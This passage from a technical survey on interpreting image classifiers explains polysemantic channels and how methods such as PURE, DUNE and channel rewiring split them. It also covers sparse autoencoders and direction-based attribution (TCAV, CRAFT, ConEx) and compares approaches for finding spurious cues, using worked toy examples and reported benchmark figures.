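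A compression test points to the same redundancy. A ConvNeXt with only 10% of its final channels, and a newly trained linear classifier, reached 87.50% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It reached 88.23% with all its channels.

The superposition that Elhage and colleagues describe combines unrelated features in one channel, while the kind in the adjoint study involves many channels that retain the same scene. A channel could detect only V shapes and still produce a picture of the whole scene, because signals from the surroundings also affect its activation. The study is good evidence against treating channels as independent, but it doesn't favour either explanation of 4e:55.

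### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The V-shape explanation of 4e:55 is the easiest to test. Researchers could draw V shapes in many materials, with no fur or shiny metal, and compare how strongly the drawings and photographs of cats and cars activate the channel. They could also edit the photographs to round off the outlines while keeping the whiskers and headlights. If the drawings produce most of the usual activation and the edited cat photographs produce little, the V-shape label is right. If the edited cat photographs still activate the channel strongly, the shape is only part of what it detects.

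Controlling which concepts a network learns would be a better way to explain mixed channels in general. A researcher could paste artificial objects into the training images of a classifier with a narrow late layer, choosing which objects look alike and which appear together. The most informative pairs of objects would look different and never appear in the same kind of scene.

Superposition predicts that objects that look different and never appear together will often share channels, because objects that never appear together can't cause false alarms. Recursive generalisation predicts that such pairs will rarely share channels and that objects that look alike or appear together will share more, because a channel grows from one object to another through similarity or a common setting. Incidental polysemanticity predicts that sharing doesn't depend on whether objects look alike or appear together.

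Training the network with different numbers of channels would show whether features share a channel because there are too few channels or by accident. Sharing caused by a shortage should disappear once there are enough channels for all the features, whereas if sharing is accidental, doubling the channels should only halve the number of feature pairs that share one. The experiment would need many training runs from different random starting weights, so that the result doesn't depend on the pairings in one network.

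Finally, researchers could look for the false alarms themselves. In the toy example, a cat and a boat together activate the car neuron, although neither does so alone. For a real neuron with output $y$, the test is whether

$$y(\text{cat and boat})-y(\text{cat})-y(\text{boat})+y(\text{neither})$$

is clearly positive on images that contain no car. Subtracting the responses to each object alone matters, because a boat might activate a car neuron slightly just by having windows. A positive result could still come from an ordinary ReLU threshold, so the same images should be tested again after resetting the shared channels to their values on an image with neither object. If the false alarm disappears then, but survives when the researchers reset other channels instead, the later neuron really is reading "car" from channels that also carry cats and boats.

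## Splitting a mixed channel by its inputs

Researchers can separate the concepts in a mixed channel without knowing how they came to share it. Several methods do this using the channels in the layer below, on the assumption that different ones activate the mixed channel for each concept. For example, a network presumably recognises a digital clock by its digits and a cauliflower by its florets, so the mixed channel's inputs should differ between the two.

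Suppose that channel 2 of the toy classifier takes its input from three channels. (They replace the ones used earlier to illustrate relevance propagation.)

| Channel below | Weight | Activation on a clock | Contribution on a clock | Activation on a cauliflower | Contribution on a cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Florets | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bright edges | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
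| Channel 2 | | | 0.8 | | 0.7 |

Before the ReLU, the channel's value is a plain sum, so each input contributes exactly its weight times its activation, $c_j=W_jq_j$. The lists of contributions for the two photographs, (0.5, 0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4, 0.3), distinguish them much better than the totals of 0.8 and 0.7, since the lists have a cosine similarity of only 0.31.

### Sorting the photographs into groups

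An earlier method used the activations of other channels in the same layer instead of the channel's inputs. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most activated a channel in a late layer of Inception-v3. For each photograph, they recorded the mean activation of each of the layer's 2,048 channels, then grouped photographs with similar activations. They averaged the activation vectors in each group and scaled the result to length 1 to get a concept vector, a weighted combination of channels.

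One channel responded most strongly to peacocks and vans, and the method found a separate vector for each. Another responded to toilet paper rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. The number of groups depends on a distance threshold that the user chooses. For a channel that responded to underwater scenes, a low threshold separated scuba divers from general scenes such as coral, and a higher one merged the two groups.

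Eight people tested the vectors by looking for an image that didn't belong with the others, and they always found it. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and people can agree on what a group of images shows even if the network doesn't treat it as a group.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) groups the photographs by the channel's inputs. It studies the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, again starting with the 100 photographs that activate each channel most. For each photograph, it attributes the channel's activation to the layer below using activation times gradient, a simple form of relevance propagation. The k-means algorithm then sorts the resulting lists of attributions into a chosen number of clusters, usually two. The centre of each cluster represents a "virtual neuron". To interpret a new photograph, PURE computes its list of attributions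 and finds the nearest centre.

In ResNet-50, this separated printed letters from orcas in one channel, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in another. Clustering made the images much more visually consistent for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels, which suggests that these are the more polysemantic ones. Of five randomly chosen channels, three looked polysemantic, and one of those seemed to respond to three things, so two clusters weren't enough for it.

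#### Inputs compared with neighbours

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two groupings by cropping each photograph to the part that activated the channel and measuring distances between the crops with CLIP. A good grouping has short distances within clusters and long ones between them. In all three networks, and with two to five clusters, PURE did better than clustering by the layer's activations. In ResNet-101, it did nearly as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a vision model used to compare their appearance directly.

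The neighbours do worse because they respond to everything in the photograph. One channel detected vegetation on the horizon, but some of its photographs also showed airplanes and others boats. The whole layer's activations therefore differed a lot between photographs that the channel responded to similarly. The channel's inputs are less sensitive to such differences because an input that detects boats matters only if the channel gives it weight.

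CLIP is an imperfect standard for judging these splits. One channel seemed to respond to triangular shapes, found in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, while PURE grouped the images by shape. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate images that look different to people or images that the model processes differently. The second is more useful for explaining a prediction, so this channel needs a better label rather than a split into two virtual neurons called "dog" and "windmill".

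Clustering can also give misleading results when one class dominates the inputs. In one channel, most of the photographs came from the class "lacewing", and their attributions were so similar that they formed one cluster while everything else went into the other. The clusters therefore reflected the makeup of the input set more than the concepts the channel detected.

K-means with two clusters will also divide any channel in two, even one that responds only to coral, so it helps to know in advance which channels are worth splitting. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes its polysemanticity score as a way to select them.

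PURE is easy to apply because it doesn't change the network, but its virtual neurons have no activations of their own, so nobody can ablate one or optimise an image to activate it. PURE also assigns each photograph to a single cluster, so if a photograph shows both a clock and a cauliflower, it attributes the whole channel to only one of them.

### Rewiring the channel

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues turned the groups into real channels. They first looked for channels that mattered to at least two classes. A channel qualified for a class if it accounted for more than 3% of the layer's total attribution to the class logit on more than 75% of the class's training images. The 3% threshold is high for a layer of 2,048 channels, where an equal share would be 0.05%.

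A channel may matter to two classes because both contain the same thing, as with two breeds of dog. To rule this out, the researchers average the attributions of the channel's inputs over all training images of each class. This gives one vector per class, the average relevance vector $\mathrm{ARV}(t)$. The channel is *γ-polysemantic* for classes $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{ARV}(t_1),\,\mathrm{ARV}(t_2)\big)<\gamma.$$

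They set γ to 0.5. Channel 1660 only just meets the definition, at 0.47 for clocks and cauliflowers, while the toy channel meets it easily, at 0.31.

The researchers then insert a new layer in which three channels replace the original. Each starts with a copy of the original's weights and loses some of them:

- The clock channel loses the weights of inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
- The cauliflower channel loses the weights of inputs that matter mainly for clocks.
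- The residual channel loses both sets, so it keeps only the inputs that neither concept can claim.

The network adds the clock and cauliflower channels and subtracts the residual. An input that belongs to one concept counts once. A shared input appears in all three channels, so it counts 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 time. The total therefore equals the original value before the ReLU, and the network's predictions don't change. The calculation for the toy photograph of a clock follows.

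| New channel | Digits | Florets | Bright edges | Value on a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cauliflower | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Residual, subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | | 0.8 |

The cauliflower channel responds to the clock because it keeps the shared input, and the residual cancels this response.

To test the method, Hesse and colleagues split every channel that met their definition in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, then measured the new channels' activations on validation images. The table gives the average activations as percentages of the original channel's activation.

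| Images of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new channel responds strongly to its own concept and slightly negatively to the other. The residual is close to zero, so the shared inputs either contribute little or cancel out. The split is much cleaner than in the toy example, where the shared input supplied more than a third of the response to the clock.

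The result comes from favourable cases, because the method selects channels whose inputs differ between the two classes, and the test leaves out images on which the original channel accounts for less than 3% of the attribution. The rows also add up to 105% and 104%, although exact recovery should give 100%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Pictures optimised with MACO showed digits and florets together for channel 1660, but largely separately for the two new channels. The clock channel's picture still had a faint cauliflower texture, which Hesse and colleagues suggest may come from the weights the two channels still share.

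### Dividing the weights without labels

The rewiring method needs class labels, handles two concepts at a time and leaves a residual that doesn't stand for anything. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed all three restrictions. DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", splits a channel into as many subunits as its inputs suggest. It works in four steps:

1. Find the image positions that activate the channel most, in a dataset that needs no labels.
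2. At each position, calculate the contributions $c_j=W_jq_j$ of all the inputs, and scale the list to a length of 1 so that only the mixture of inputs matters.
3. Cluster the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups, chooses their number itself and leaves ambiguous points out. Average each cluster's lists to get a representative $\tilde r^{(c)}$.
4. Divide each input's weight among the subunits, one for each cluster.

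For the last step, DUNE compares how strongly input $j$ features in the representatives. A group $S$ of subunits wins the input if all its members exceed all the others by a margin ρ between 0 and 1:

$$\rho\cdot\min_{c\in S}|\tilde r^{(c)}_j|>\max_{c\notin S}|\tilde r^{(c)}_j|.$$

The smallest group that satisfies this condition divides the weight equally among its members. If no group does, all $K$ subunits share it:

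$$w^{(c)}_j=\begin{cases}W_j/|S| & \text{if } S \text{ wins and } c\in S,\\ 0 & \text{if } S \text{ wins and } c\notin S,\\ W_j/K & \text{if no group wins.}\end{cases}$$

In the toy example, the representatives are (0.86, 0, 0.51) for clocks and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for cauliflowers. With ρ = 0.5, an input goes to a single subunit only if its value in that subunit's representative is more than twice its value in the other. Digits therefore go to the clock subunit and florets to the cauliflower subunit. Bright edges, at 0.51 and 0.6, don't meet this threshold, so each subunit gets a weight of 0.15 for them.

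On the photograph of a clock, where the inputs are (1, 0, 1), the clock subunit's value is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and the cauliflower subunit's value is 0.15. They sum to 0.8, and no residual is needed.

### From subunits to contributions

Whichever group wins an input, the subunits' weights for it add up to the original weight. DUNE divides the bias $b$ in the same way, so that its parts add up to $b$. The values of the subunits must therefore add up to the channel's value before the ReLU:

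$$\sum_c a^{(c)}=\sum_j q_j\sum_c w^{(c)}_j+\sum_c b^{(c)}=\sum_j W_jq_j+b.$$

At the last layer, multiplying each subunit's value by the channel's class weight gives that subunit's share of the channel's contribution. Channel 2 has a weight of 1.5 for "digital clock", so its contribution of 1.2 splits into 1.5 × 0.65 = 0.975 from the clock subunit and 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225 from the cauliflower subunit.

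The ReLU needs some care. Where the channel's total is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the subunits' shares pass through as they are. Where the total is negative, the channel outputs zero, so the shares at that position must be set to zero as well. If $g(x,y)$ is 1 at positions with a positive total and 0 elsewhere, the contribution of subunit $c$ to class $k$ is

$$r^{(c)}_k=\frac{w_k}{N}\sum_{x,y}g(x,y)\,a^{(c)}(x,y),$$

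where $w_k$ is the channel's weight for the class and $N$ is the number of positions. These contributions add up exactly to the channel's own. The formula is activation times gradient, applied to the subunits. In earlier layers, any complete rule from the section on contribution can supply the channel's total, but the rule then has to follow the subunits through all the layers above.

In ResNet-50, the last channels also receive the block's input through the shortcut. Splitting the weights of the last convolution doesn't divide the shortcut's contribution, so it has to count as one more input or remain a separate share.

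#### An exact total with questionable shares

The photograph in the toy example shows only a clock, but the cauliflower subunit contributes 0.225 because the clock's bright edges activate it. Under the earlier definition of a concept's contribution, the whole 1.2 should be attributed to the clock and none of it to the cauliflower.

The shares also depend on the margin. With ρ = 0.9, an input needs to feature only about 11% more strongly in one subunit's representative to go to that subunit alone, and bright edges go to the cauliflower subunit. The same photograph then gives 0.75 for the clock and 0.45 for the cauliflower, which again add up to 1.2.

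DUNE chooses ρ for each channel by testing which value makes subunits respond most to their own cluster and least to the others. If we measure this by the difference between the two subunits, averaged over the clock and cauliflower photographs, both margins score 0.45. Completeness doesn't give a reason to prefer either division, because every division of the shared weight gives the right total.

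PURE would correctly assign the whole 1.2 to the clock, because this photograph's list of contributions matches the clock cluster. Applying the same rule separately at each position might also work when a clock and a cauliflower appear in different parts of a photograph. It would fail where both affect the same position, so dividing the weights is more sensible there.

It is therefore safest to read 0.975 as the amount of the score that came through inputs typical of clocks, including half of an input that clocks and cauliflowers share. That is still more informative than crediting 1.2 to a channel called "cauliflower". It is more accurate when the shared inputs matter less, which seems to be the case in the channels that Hesse and colleagues split.

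Negative values are another reason to distinguish a subunit's share of the score from the effect of removing it. Suppose that at some position the clock subunit has a value of 1.0 and the cauliflower subunit has a value of −0.4. The channel outputs 0.6, and multiplying by the class weight gives 0.9, of which the clock subunit's share is 1.5 and the cauliflower subunit's is −0.6. Removing the clock subunit would leave −0.4, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the score would fall by only 0.9 even though the clock subunit's share is 1.5.

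### Tests against sparse autoencoders

The main alternative to splitting channels is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the layer's activations only approximately. Bağcı and colleagues compared the two approaches on DINOv2, which is a vision transformer and not a convolutional network, and on other models including one convolutional classifier, ConvNeXtV2. They used four measures:

- *Coherence* is the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most, according to the model's own representation.
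- *Simulation* is the correlation score from Oikarinen and Weng's test, with a label of one concept per unit.
- *Accuracy* is the share of images classified correctly after the method's reconstruction replaces the original activations.
- *R²* is the share of the variance in the original activations that the reconstruction keeps.

The table shows all four as percentages, with two of the strongest autoencoders.

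| Model | Units | Coherence | Simulation | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| DINOv2 | DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |
| DINOv2 | Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DINOv2 | Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Original | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.7 | 100 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.7 | 100 |
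| ConvNeXtV2 | Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Archetypal autoencoder | 17.4 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 73.9 |

On DINOv2, DUNE is at least as good as the autoencoders on both measures of interpretability, and it keeps all of the variance in the activations. Three vision-language models judged which of two units had the more coherent top images. They chose DUNE's subunits in 67% of comparisons, which put it second of 12. Semi-NMF, an older method of splitting activations into parts, was chosen in 78% but kept only 57% of the variance.

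The convolutional results are much weaker. DUNE more than tripled the coherence of ConvNeXtV2's channels, but their simulation score rose only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 33.0. The judges ranked DUNE fourth of six. The autoencoders also barely reduced this model's accuracy, so there was less to gain from an exact split.

For explaining a classifier's predictions, the flat simulation score is more worrying than the rise in coherence is reassuring. Each subunit's strongest images look more alike, but a single label is still a poor guide to how the subunit behaves on other images, including those that activate it weakly.

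The coherence score is also easy to inflate. Bağcı and colleagues clustered DINOv2's raw activations and used the cluster centres as units. One version scored 78.6 on coherence, well above DUNE, but the vision-language judges ranked it below a version of DUNE that divided the weights at random. Its centres came from the same representation that the score uses to compare images, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

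The random version is a control that produces just as many subunits but ignores the inputs' contributions. Its coherence was 35.7 and its simulation score 13.4, close to those of the original units. DUNE's improvement on DINOv2 therefore comes from the way it groups the inputs, not just from having more subunits.

#### Removing a concept through its subunits

Attribution to subunits also passed a more practical test on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures. Bağcı and colleagues asked it questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and used activation times gradient to measure each subunit's contribution to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. They then zeroed the subunits that accounted for 80% of the positive contributions and had the model describe the picture again.

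The target object, such as the cake, disappeared from 54% of the descriptions, while 67% of the other objects remained. Zeroing original units chosen in the same way removed the target from only 15% of the descriptions, and zeroing autoencoder units from at most 11%. Forcing the units to negative values instead of zero narrowed the gap, with the best autoencoder setting removing 53% of the targets and keeping 60% of the other objects.

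So the contributions identify subunits that the model relies on for a particular object. The test didn't include randomly divided subunits, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from grouping the inputs correctly. Also, LLaVA-OneVision is not an image classifier, and its vision component is a transformer.

### What the split depends on

The number of subunits depends on the clustering settings, so it doesn't reliably count a channel's concepts. DUNE produced about four subunits per DINOv2 unit on average when it used each unit's 60,000 strongest positions, and eight when it used 400,000. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 positions to 750 raised this to 11. Each setting therefore gives a different answer about whether a channel is polysemantic, especially if the additional clusters are narrower versions of the same concept.

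The dataset matters at least as much. If it contains no digital clocks, no clock cluster can form, and the toy channel stays unsplit and appears to respond only to cauliflowers. Its contribution to "digital clock" would count as a contribution from cauliflower, and R² would still be 100%. O'Mahony and colleagues acknowledge that their concept vectors depend on the data used for clustering, and later methods have the same dependence.

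Hesse and colleagues compare averages over classes, so their method can't separate two concepts that appear in the same class, such as a clock's digits and its casing. PURE and DUNE don't have this restriction. Hesse and colleagues expect their method to work better in later layers, where channels correspond more closely to classes.

DUNE splits each channel separately, so subunits from different channels may respond to the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues suggest using correlated activations to find and remove these duplicates, but removing them would make the reconstruction inexact. Adding up the duplicates' contributions instead keeps it exact, though someone must still decide which subunits respond to the same concept.

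DUNE's subunits are also dense, meaning that most are nonzero on most images, and many of those values are negative. Splitting ResNet-50's last layer eight ways would produce about 16,000 signed contributions for every prediction. A sparse autoencoder activates far fewer units, so its list of contributions is shorter and easier to read.

#### The assumption about inputs

All the methods that group inputs assume that different concepts reach a channel through different inputs. PURE presents this as a hypothesis. Bağcı and colleagues describe it as established by PURE and by Hesse and colleagues, but those studies relied on the assumption without testing it separately.

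Two results provide some indirect support. The random control shows that the inputs carry information about concepts, and Hesse and colleagues' comparison with WordNet suggests that different inputs usually indicate different concepts. But the methods also depend on the reverse, that different concepts have different inputs. If this doesn't hold, they will miss some polysemantic channels.

The reverse could easily fail if the layer below is polysemantic too. Suppose one channel there responds to both clocks and cauliflowers and supplies most of channel 2's activation. The contributions would look much the same for both objects, and every method described here would treat channel 2 as responding to a single concept. Tracing the attributions through several layers might reveal the difference further down. Dreyer and colleagues propose clustering these longer circuits, but all three methods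 use only the layer directly below.

A network can also detect one concept through different inputs. It might recognise a dog's head by the snout in profile and by the eyes from the front. Grouping by inputs would then split the concept into two subunits. This is less harmful, since their contributions can be added up again, but it would make the channel look polysemantic.

Researchers could test this assumption better with a classifier trained on images with artificial objects, as proposed above for explaining mixed channels. They could find the channels that respond to two of the objects and compare the inputs for each object without any clustering. The share of these channels whose inputs differ would show how often the assumption holds. Researchers would also know which object was in each image, so they could check how much of a channel's contribution goes to a subunit for an object that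 isn't there, as 0.225 did in the toy example.

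## Attributing a prediction to directions across channels

Splitting a channel separates the concepts inside it but doesn't combine channels that share a concept, such as "dog" in the ResNet-50 with over a hundred dog-related channels. Another approach explains predictions with weighted combinations of channels.

Such a combination is called a direction. It is a list of weights, one for each channel in the layer, usually scaled to length 1. In a layer with three channels, (0.8, 0, 0.6) combines the first and third. A single channel is the special case with one nonzero weight, so (0, 1, 0) is channel 2.

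A direction can be used in two ways. Reading it means multiplying each activation by its weight in the direction and adding up the products. Rebuilding means writing the activations as a weighted sum of directions and finding each direction's coefficient. The two methods give the same number for single channels, but can give different numbers for overlapping directions. Suppose a layer's two activations are (2, 1.5) and the available directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The activations are exactly 2.5 times the second direction, so the first direction's coefficient is 0, while reading the first direction gives 2.

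### Finding the directions

#### From examples of a concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, starts with a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects images of the concept and a set of random images, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart from a layer's activations. The classifier's weights form a direction $v_K$ for concept $K$. TCAV then measures how fast the logit of class $k$ rises when the activations $a$ of image $x$ move slightly in that direction:

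$$S_{k,K}(x)=\nabla_a z_k(x)\cdot v_K.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this slope is positive. To guard against chance results, the user repeats the procedure with other random images and compares the scores with scores for directions learned only from random images.

TCAV measures sensitivity and doesn't divide up the class score, so it resembles internal influence more than a complete rule. At the last layer, the slope is the same for every photograph. It equals $w_k\cdot v_K$, where $w_k$ contains the class's weights, so the TCAV score can only be 0% or 100%. TCAV is more informative in earlier layers, where the slope changes from image to image.

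#### By factorising the activations

Other methods look for directions without a concept in mind. They put the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per image or image position and one column per channel, and approximate it by the product of two matrices:

$$\min_{U,D}\ \|A-UD^\top\|^2.$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and each row of $U$ gives how much of each direction is needed to rebuild one row of $A$. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat several well-known methods as this problem with different constraints.

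| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means | Each row uses exactly one direction |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No amount and no weight is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the amounts, and few are nonzero |

CRAFT, a 2023 method also developed by a team led by Thomas Fel, uses NMF, which suits the non-negative activations after a ReLU. NMF can only add directions together, so each direction tends to describe a part of what is in the image. CRAFT analyzes one class at a time, so it doesn't directly show which concepts several classes share.

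#### With sparse autoencoders

CODEC trained its sparse autoencoder on contributions. When trained on activations instead, a sparse autoencoder computes the amounts $u$ and the rebuilt activations $\hat a$ as follows:

$$u=\sigma\big(W(a-b_0)+b_1\big),\qquad \hat a=Du+b_0,$$

where $\sigma$ sets many of the amounts to zero, and $W$, $D$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ come from training. There are usually several times as many directions as channels. Training works in small batches, so the method can handle far more data than NMF can. It also rebuilds activations better. With 2,000 directions on the vision transformer DINOv2, a standard sparse autoencoder kept 89.5% of the variance in Fel and colleagues' tests, compared with 67.4% for the better of two variants of NMF.

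An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using directions that people can't understand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of three designs on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs. All 27 combinations kept at least 89% of the variance. To test the directions, they used a model to caption each square of a 4-by-4 grid laid over the photographs. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a direction. The language model named the concept and used the name to predict activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

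Sparser designs did not reliably score higher. The design with 0.8% of its units active averaged 0.35, the one with a fifth active averaged 0.08, and the one with about half active averaged 0.26. The scores also did not agree with the MonoSemanticity score, which compares the images that activate a unit.

The low scores may be partly due to the test itself. The language model is given captions instead of the photographs, and a caption such as "brown texture" omits much of what a unit might respond to. The test's results correlated with people's at 0.62, but on only 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. Photographs with reliable concept labels would allow a more direct test, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a lack of such data for complex images.

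### How credit passes to a direction

At the last layer, the exact split into channels also gives a split into directions. Write the mean activations as a sum of directions plus an error $\varepsilon$, so that $\bar a=\sum_i u_i d_i+\varepsilon$. The logit is then

$$z_k=b_k+w_k\cdot\bar a=b_k+\sum_i u_i\,(w_k\cdot d_i)+w_k\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The contribution of direction $i$ is $u_i\,(w_k\cdot d_i)$, the amount of the direction times the class's weight for it. If the direction is a single channel, this is the channel's weight times its mean activation, as before. A sparse autoencoder's constant $b_0$ adds the same amount to the logit for every image, so we can include that amount in the bias.

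The last term is the part of the score that is not attributed to any direction. Suppose two channels have activations of 2 and 1, their weights for "digital clock" are 2.0 and −1.0, and the only direction is (0.8, 0.6). The best reconstruction of the activations is 2.2 times the direction.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 1.76 | 1.32 | 2.2 |
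| Error | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.8 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |

The error accounts for 3.2% of the activations' squared size but 27% of the logit, because the class weights align twice as closely with the error as with the direction. Methods that minimise squared error don't use the class weights, so even a reconstruction with very low error may leave out something that matters for a particular class. An explanation should therefore list the error beside the directions. Otherwise it explains the score of the rebuilt activations, here 2.2, instead of the network's actual score.

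The split also depends on which directions are available. With activations of (2, 1.5) and weights of (2, −1), the two channels contribute 4 and −1.5, while the single direction (0.8, 0.6) contributes 2.5. Both splits give the exact total of 2.5, but the second doesn't show that the channels partly cancel.

### Tracing directions across layers

To share credit among directions in earlier layers, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, extended integrated gradients and applied the method to ResNet-50. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they took the activations of all the channels at one position. They favoured positions that contributed more to the output, since a random choice would mostly have picked backgrounds. They then sorted these activations into eight times as many clusters as the layer had channels, and used the cluster centres as directions. A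 regression that favours zeros finds the amount $u_{pq}$ of direction $q$ at position $p$. The contribution to a target $T$ is

$$r_{pq}=u_{pq}\int_0^1\frac{\partial T}{\partial u_{pq}}(\alpha U)\,d\alpha.$$

The target can be a class or a direction in a later layer, so the method can trace a concept through the network. For example, a "bird chest" direction contributed to both "house finch" and "junco", which a class-by-class method would analyse separately.

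The path runs from zero to the rebuilt activations and leaves out the reconstruction error, so the contributions add up to the change in output between those two points. When the target is a class, the output is a probability instead of a logit, so it also depends on the other classes. When the target is a later direction, the method measures how far the activations extend along that direction, instead of using the direction's coefficient in the reconstruction. In the earlier example, the direction (1, 0) would have a value of 2 to explain even though its coefficient in the sum is zero.

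Kim and colleagues tested the directions by removing or inserting them in order of contribution and measuring the effect on the predicted class. Their clusters did better than a sparse autoencoder in most blocks, but the autoencoder did better in the last stage. They considered the autoencoder's concepts there less convincing, based on the top three for a photograph of a grasshopper. To test attribution between layers, they removed earlier directions in order of contribution and measured how much a later direction weakened. It weakened much faster than when they removed directions in random order. This shows that the contributions rank earlier directions better than chance, but the test used only 20 images and did not include another attribution rule for comparison.

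### ConEx: concepts with names and locations

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automate the choice of concepts that TCAV leaves to the user. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers.
2. A segmentation model outlines the attributes in photographs. The method drops those that appear in fewer than 15% of the class's images or cover too little of the object.
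3. The direction for an attribute is the average activation over 100 outlined regions that show it, minus the average over 100 regions that show other attributes.
4. A map of where the direction is active, multiplied by relevance from layer-wise relevance propagation, shows where the attribute affects the prediction.
5. The method blacks out the attribute's region and weights its map by the relative fall in the class's probability.

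If blacking out the ears lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, "floppy ears" gets a weight of 0.25. These weights need not sum to any particular total, for the same reasons that the losses from removing channels one at a time need not.

The researchers tested the combined heatmap by revealing or hiding pixels in order of importance and measuring the network's confidence. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the score for revealing pixels (insertion) was 59.1, compared with 58.0 for the best of eight other methods. The score for hiding them (deletion), where lower is better, was 8.5, compared with 9.5. The researchers also tested ConEx on computer-generated birds with removable parts, using a correlation-based score to measure how well each part's importance matched the effect of removing it. ConEx scored 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the next best method.

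These gains are modest and concern the location of the evidence more than the names. In one study, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept and looked for the matching one among five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept methods. However, they could select up to three candidates, so 20% isn't the right baseline for guessing.

Outlining the concepts improved the directions. The average similarity between a direction and new examples of its concept was 0.68 with outlining and 0.59 when the researchers used whole photographs. A direction learned from whole photographs of floppy-eared dogs, for example, probably also represents grass to some extent.

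The same filtering prevents ConEx from detecting background cues that a network relies on. Its attributes come from a description of the class and must lie on the object, so if a network recognises hummingbirds by the feeder beside them, ConEx can't identify the feeder.

### Finding cues a classifier shouldn't use

A spurious cue is a feature that often appears with a class but isn't part of it. Two studies searched ImageNet classifiers for such cues, one using single channels and the other using directions across channels.

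#### With channels

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Such networks classify less accurately, but images optimised to activate their channels are easier to recognise. For each class, they averaged the contribution of each channel in the last convolutional layer over the images the network assigned to that class, then kept the five channels with the highest averages.

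Doing this for 232 classes, with five channels each, gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a channel. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five images of the class that most activated the channel, along with heatmaps and pictures altered to activate it more. They decided whether the channel responded to the object, a separate object or the background. A majority considered 160 pairs spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five channels were spurious.

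Singla and Feizi also used the heatmaps to test ordinary networks. They added noise to the regions that a channel responded to and measured the fall in accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of its test images of drakes. Noise on a spurious region, such as water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. So a cue that people found through one network also affected the accuracy of another.

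#### With principal components

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, replaced the channels with directions. They also start with the list $r(x)$ of final-channel contributions to a class on image $x$. They apply PCA to these lists over the class's training images, which gives perpendicular components $v_l$, ordered by how much of the variation they capture. (CODEC's modes also come from contributions, but from all classes together.) Each contribution is an activation times a fixed weight, so a component is still a weighted combination of channels. Its contribution to the logit is

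$$\alpha_l(x)=(\mathbf 1\cdot v_l)\,\big((r(x)-\bar r)\cdot v_l\big),\qquad z_k(x)=b_k+\mathbf 1\cdot\bar r+\sum_l\alpha_l(x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the class average and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. There are as many components as channels, so the split has no error term. It measures each component against the average image of the class instead of against zero.

For each class, the researchers generated a picture for each of the top 128 components, starting from a plain grey image, and kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. One person then looked for spurious components, whose picture and top training images showed something other than the class's object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes.

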